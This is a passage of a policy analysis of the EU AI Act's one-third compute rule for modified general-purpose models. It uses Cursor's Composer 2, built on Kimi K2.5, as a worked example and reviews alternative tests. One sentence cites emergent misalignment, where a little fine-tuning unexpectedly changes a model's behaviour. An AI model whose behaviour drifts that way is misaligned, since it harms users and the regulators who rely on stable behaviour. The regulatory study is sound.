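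These token counts also give an estimate in FLOP. With 32 billion active parameters and about 31.2 trillion tokens, 6PD gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, so the threshold is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Three times the original compute is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds this threshold and both placeholders, so the conclusion is the same whichever is used.

Mistakenly using all 1.04 trillion of Kimi K2.5's parameters, instead of only the active ones, would cut the calculated ratio to 9% and make the modifier wrongly appear to fall below the one-third threshold.

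Robinson's figure may include computation that the narrow definition leaves out, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning. But excluding those answers alone is unlikely to bring Cursor below the threshold. Suppose all of Cursor's compute went to reinforcement learning and it generated ten answers for each one it trained on. Under the narrow definition, which counts only the training, the modification would still be 69% of the original compute. To fall below a third, Cursor would have had to generate more than 24 answers for each one it trained on. Robinson's figure might also include failed experiments, but all the excluded work together would have to make up almost 90% of the figure to bring Cursor below the threshold.

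Cursor had a reason to emphasise its own contribution, because critics were asking why it hadn't disclosed the base model. But it would be below the threshold only if it had overstated the ratio of its compute to the original model's by a factor of nine.

Composer 2 may also have moved into a stricter class than its base. Kimi K2.5 appears to be below 10^25 FLOP, although Moonshot hasn't published the compute for its reinforcement learning or private synthetic data. Those would have to add 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the model to reach that threshold. The estimates for Composer 2's base and Cursor's training add up to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is roughly right and Composer 2 is a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that it carries systemic risk.

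Cursor could argue that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model because it specialises in programming. The Commission counts code as text, so the model meets the usual compute and language criterion, but the Commission exempts models that perform only a narrow set of tasks well. Composer 2 also plans work, searches the web and answers questions, which makes the argument harder to defend.

The benchmark results suggest that the modification also meets the underlying criterion of a significant change in capabilities. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives scores on Cursor's own benchmark of 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 and 61.3 for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rises from 47.3 to 61.7. The evidence is weaker on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of fixing software problems, where Composer 2 scored 73.7 and Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's setup but 73.0 in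 Moonshot's.

The next version, Composer 2.5, appears to be even further above the threshold. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the compute budget went to additional training and reinforcement learning. If that budget includes Kimi's original training, Cursor added 5.7 times the original compute. If it covers only Cursor's own spending, the ratio of added to original compute can't be calculated from the percentage.

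Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that this version starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. It also announces a much larger model that Cursor is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. The one-third rule won't apply to that model, because there is no original model whose compute Cursor would have to estimate.

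## Proposals that would reduce reliance on the estimate

The one-third rule can give a misleading result even when a modifier knows both compute figures exactly, because some kinds of training change a model a great deal with little compute. Researchers and companies have proposed several alternatives, some of which would spare modifiers the estimate, while others would catch changes that the compute ratio misses.

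### Large changes from little compute

Reasoning training is the best-known example. The first three rows of the table come from Epoch AI, and the last is a fine-tuning result that Erben and colleagues cite.

| Modified model | Added compute as a share of the original | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-high, compared with GPT-4o | Probably under 10% | GPQA Diamond (science) | 48% | 77% |
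| OpenAI's o1-high, compared with GPT-4o | Probably under 10% | MATH Level 5 | 50% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | About 20% | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 10% | 71% |
| A model with 1.3 billion parameters | About 2% | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45% | 68% |

All of these are below one third. OpenAI and DeepSeek were developing their own models, so the rule for modifiers did not apply to them. But DeepSeek published the weights of its base model, so another company could have done the same training on it without reaching the threshold.

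The o1 comparison is the least certain. Epoch AI is guessing that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and is also guessing how much compute OpenAI added. o1 also takes longer to produce each answer, which accounts for part of the gain. All four tests cover mathematics or science. Erben and colleagues find that compute is a weak but usable predictor of average performance across many tasks, but a poor predictor of performance on any single task. The one-third rule is therefore most likely to miss a modification that greatly improves a few abilities.

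The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, also objected to the reliance on compute. In its response to the 2025 consultation, it warned that a rigid compute threshold creates legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the law covers (summarized in BSA, 2025).

When defining general-purpose models, the European Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one at present, because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission says it will keep looking for criteria that smaller companies can assess, and may consider benchmarks. The argument that compute is easy to estimate is weaker for modifiers, which have to estimate the compute of a model they did not train.

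Epoch AI also sees reasons to keep compute metrics. Developers allocate compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. In its view, a threshold could pick out models for closer scrutiny without predicting exactly what they can do.

### Comparing the two models directly

A modifier can usually run both the original model and its own version, so it could measure the change without knowing how much compute went into either. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues wrote it for the Commission's Joint Research Centre as part of the same expert pool as Erben and colleagues.

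Their preferred method compares capability profiles. A tester gives each model tasks of increasing difficulty and works out its level in four cognitive domains. The distance between the models is the sum of the absolute differences:

d = |a1 − b1| + |a2 − b2| + |a3 − b3| + |a4 − b4|

Here a1 to a4 are the original model's levels, and b1 to b4 are the modified model's. If the modification raises one level by 0.5 and lowers another by 0.2, the distance is 0.7.

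Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered using only the largest single difference, but the sum handles successive modifications better. If one round of training raises the first level by 0.5 and a later round raises the second by 0.5, the sum is 1.0 but the largest difference is only 0.5. With the sum, a company could not hide a large overall change by spreading it over several releases, as the one-third rule may allow.

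The other method compares individual answers. Two models can get the same share of questions right while disagreeing about many of them. The study uses a measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), which corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right 64% of the time and would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they give the same answer to 90% of the questions, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71. The modification has changed some of the answers without changing the accuracy.

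Neither method can replace the other. For example, a modified model might answer every easy and medium question as before but solve a new class of hard ones, which would change its profile a lot but its overall agreement with the original only a little. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by their range of tasks, and because profiles depend less on the choice of benchmark. They concede that a model's propensities (how it tends to behave) can become riskier while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave measuring this to future work.

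Testing takes effort, so the study also considers proxies that are easier to measure: the cost of the modification, its compute, the amount and variety of data, and the number of parameters changed. A regulator could measure these in absolute terms or relative to the original model. But the same amount of compute has different effects depending on the training method, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. No proxy applies to every modification. For example, storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision can change its behaviour without using any training data or significant compute.

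Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that only experiments can establish how well a proxy predicts behavioural change. They propose choosing one modification method, applying it at different strengths to several models, and measuring how much each model's capability profile changes. If a proxy predicts that change well, the regulator can convert a limit on behavioural change into a limit on the proxy. They did not run these experiments. The same procedure could show whether one third is a sensible fraction and whether it should differ between methods such as low-rank fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

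The main obstacle is that nobody has set the limit on behavioural change. Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to propose one, calling it a policy choice that needs data on how many modified models each possible limit would capture. Timing is also a problem, because a company can compare its planned compute with a threshold before training starts but can test the modified model only once it exists. For systemic-risk models, where a modifier may have to notify the Commission before training ends, behavioural tests could supplement a compute forecast but not replace it.

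In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft proposed letting companies choose a capability test instead of the compute threshold. It called capability evaluations the best metric but accepted compute for now, because benchmarks go out of date quickly and lack common standards. Microsoft sent the paper to the German economics ministry in June 2025, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025)).

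For systemic-risk models, Microsoft suggested that it should be enough for the modified model to score no higher than the original in a majority of relevant benchmark categories. Its six possible categories included scientific reasoning, software engineering, and autonomy and tool use. A model could improve greatly in two of the six and still pass. If Kimi K2.5 had been a systemic-risk model, Composer 2 might have passed this test even though Cursor apparently added three times the original compute, provided the model's gains were confined to software engineering and tool use. If the test were optional, a modifier could also pick whichever route gave the lighter result.

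### Adding a risk test to the compute threshold

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep the one-third threshold and add a second test. Their "compute and consequence scanning" test has two parts:

- **Compute:** the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses at least a third of the FLOP originally used to train the model.
- **Consequence scanning:** the modifier also becomes a provider if a technically informed scan indicates major risks resulting from the modification, even if its compute is below a third.

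Either part is sufficient unless the company produces extensive evidence to the contrary. A significant change in any risk relevant under the Act triggers the ordinary provider duties, while the heavier duties of Article 55 apply only if the change relates to systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg attribute the compute part to the AI Office's April 2025 draft, but that draft used fixed thresholds for modifiers. Their version is close to the final rule.

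The scan comes from Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and how easy they are to detect. The company considers how each failure could affect everyone involved. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally raise no major concern, but fine-tuning on news reports about crimes might, because the model could start falsely accusing real people of offences.

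Hacker and Holweg considered two simpler rules. One would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified unless thorough testing showed otherwise, which they thought too burdensome for small companies. The other would rely on compute alone, which they rejected because even a small amount of fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly. They think a threshold as high as one third is justifiable only alongside a scan.

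This would catch some of the changes that the compute ratio misses, but it would not remove the need for an estimate. To show that it is not a provider, a company would need a clean scan and proof that it used less than a third of the original compute. The scan also assesses only risk, while the Commission's underlying test covers generality and capabilities as well. A modification that made a model much more capable without an obvious new danger could therefore pass both the scan and the compute threshold.

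A more serious problem is that the test is unpredictable. "Major risk" has no numerical limit and the modifier carries out its own scan, so two careful companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same dataset. The test could also turn a small company into a provider after a few hours of fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg would reduce these problems by creating an intermediate set of duties. Companies making substantial modifications would carry out a proportionate risk evaluation before release, and the rest would need only an internal analysis and documentation. This would require changing the rules, preferably through a delegated act.

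### Disclosing the original figure

The most direct solution would be to require the original provider to share its training compute with modifiers. The provider already has to record this figure for the AI Office, so sharing it would add little work. It would also make the placeholders largely unnecessary.

The main argument against disclosing the original model's training compute is trade secrecy. Microsoft's paper says that modifiers may have no basis for knowing this figure, but also that it could be highly sensitive. Its sensitivity depends on what else is public. If a developer has released the weights, anyone can estimate the number of training tokens by dividing the compute by six times the number of active parameters. For a closed model, a figure of 10^26 FLOP would suggest a training cost of roughly $140 million, assuming H100 chips at $2 an hour and 40% utilisation. Competitors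 could compare that cost with the model's performance to judge how efficient the developer's methods are.

These concerns are real, but they don't justify withholding everything, because a modifier rarely needs the exact number. The provider could publish a minimum instead. If it stated that a model took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, modifiers could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP under the one-third rule, ten times the placeholder, and the statement would reveal little about the true figure.

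The AI Office could also tell a modifier whether its planned compute is below a third of the original model's training compute. It would have to limit the number of questions, because a competitor could use the answers to work out the original figure. If the competitor knew only that the original took between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, seven well-chosen questions would narrow that to a range about 4% wide.

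Hacker and Holweg suggest a similar compromise for a different purpose. They propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models, so that investigators can check whether a fault was already present in the original. Providers unwilling to deposit a model could show their evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. The same arrangement could work for compute figures. The repository would also keep deposited models available for behavioural comparisons after their developers had withdrawn them.

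### Checking what providers declare

A disclosed compute figure is useful only if it is accurate. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report two estimates to the regulator, one based on hardware and one on parameters and data. Their main framework combines the two using the geometric mean, √(a × b), but their draft guidance uses the harmonic mean. The choice makes little difference for most models, but the two estimates for Llama 3.2 1B differ about tenfold. Their geometric mean is 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP and their harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10^23, so the threshold for anyone modifying that model would depend on which mean the regulator adopted.

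Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten between the estimates as evidence of non-compliance. The estimates for Llama 3.2 1B differ by slightly less than that, even though one of them is clearly wrong as a measure of training compute. To apply the one-third rule, a regulator would need to investigate much smaller gaps.

Dual reporting can reveal mistakes, but a dishonest provider could understate its chip-hours and token count by the same factor. The regulator could compare the figures with the energy used for training or with cloud companies' billing records. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would have difficulty demanding such records. They suggest that providers could instead volunteer the records as proof of compliance, and they also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.

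Their other proposal is to flag models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. A flag can't prove that a provider under-reported, because distillation and reasoning training can have the same effect.

Such flags could be more useful for modifications than for original models. If a company declares that it used 5% of the original compute, but its model scores far higher than the original, either the declaration is too low or a small amount of training has changed the model significantly. Both possibilities are relevant to whether the company is a provider, so the regulator would have reason to investigate before knowing which was true.

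But the regulator would have to find these companies first. Modifiers that consider themselves below the threshold file nothing, and their clusters may be too small to attract attention. Erben and colleagues point to a former US rule that required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second. The 512 chips that Prime Intellect used for INTELLECT-3 have a combined peak of about 5 × 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly 200 times below that reporting level.

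The proposed reports would also go to the AI Office, not to modifiers. They would make the compute figure for the original model more reliable, but a modifier would still have to estimate it unless the AI Office shared it in some form.

### Fixed thresholds for every modifier

A fixed threshold, as in the April 2025 draft, would remove the original model's compute from the calculation. Each company would compare its own logs with a published number. If the threshold were 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the current lower placeholder, Prime Intellect would almost certainly be the provider of INTELLECT-3.

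A low fixed threshold would also cover some of the reasoning training that the one-third ratio misses. For example, reasoning training that used a fifth of DeepSeek-V3's compute would take about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below a third of the original but more than 20 times the lower placeholder. However, it would also cover many modifications that barely change a large model.

The Commission preferred a relative threshold because a fixed one treats models of different sizes unequally. Under a fixed threshold, a company would still need to know the original model's class if the Commission kept separate values for ordinary and systemic-risk models, and the Commission would have to revise those values as training runs grew.

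Counting tokens instead of FLOP would deal with the objection about size. Pacchiardi and colleagues include the amount of data among their possible proxies, and a modifier can count its own training tokens. But a fixed limit of, say, 1 trillion tokens would be 7% of DeepSeek-V3's training data and two thirds of the data for a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Microsoft considers data a far less reliable proxy than compute, because quality matters more than volume. A token limit would also work badly for reinforcement learning, where generating answers that are later discarded can use most of the compute.
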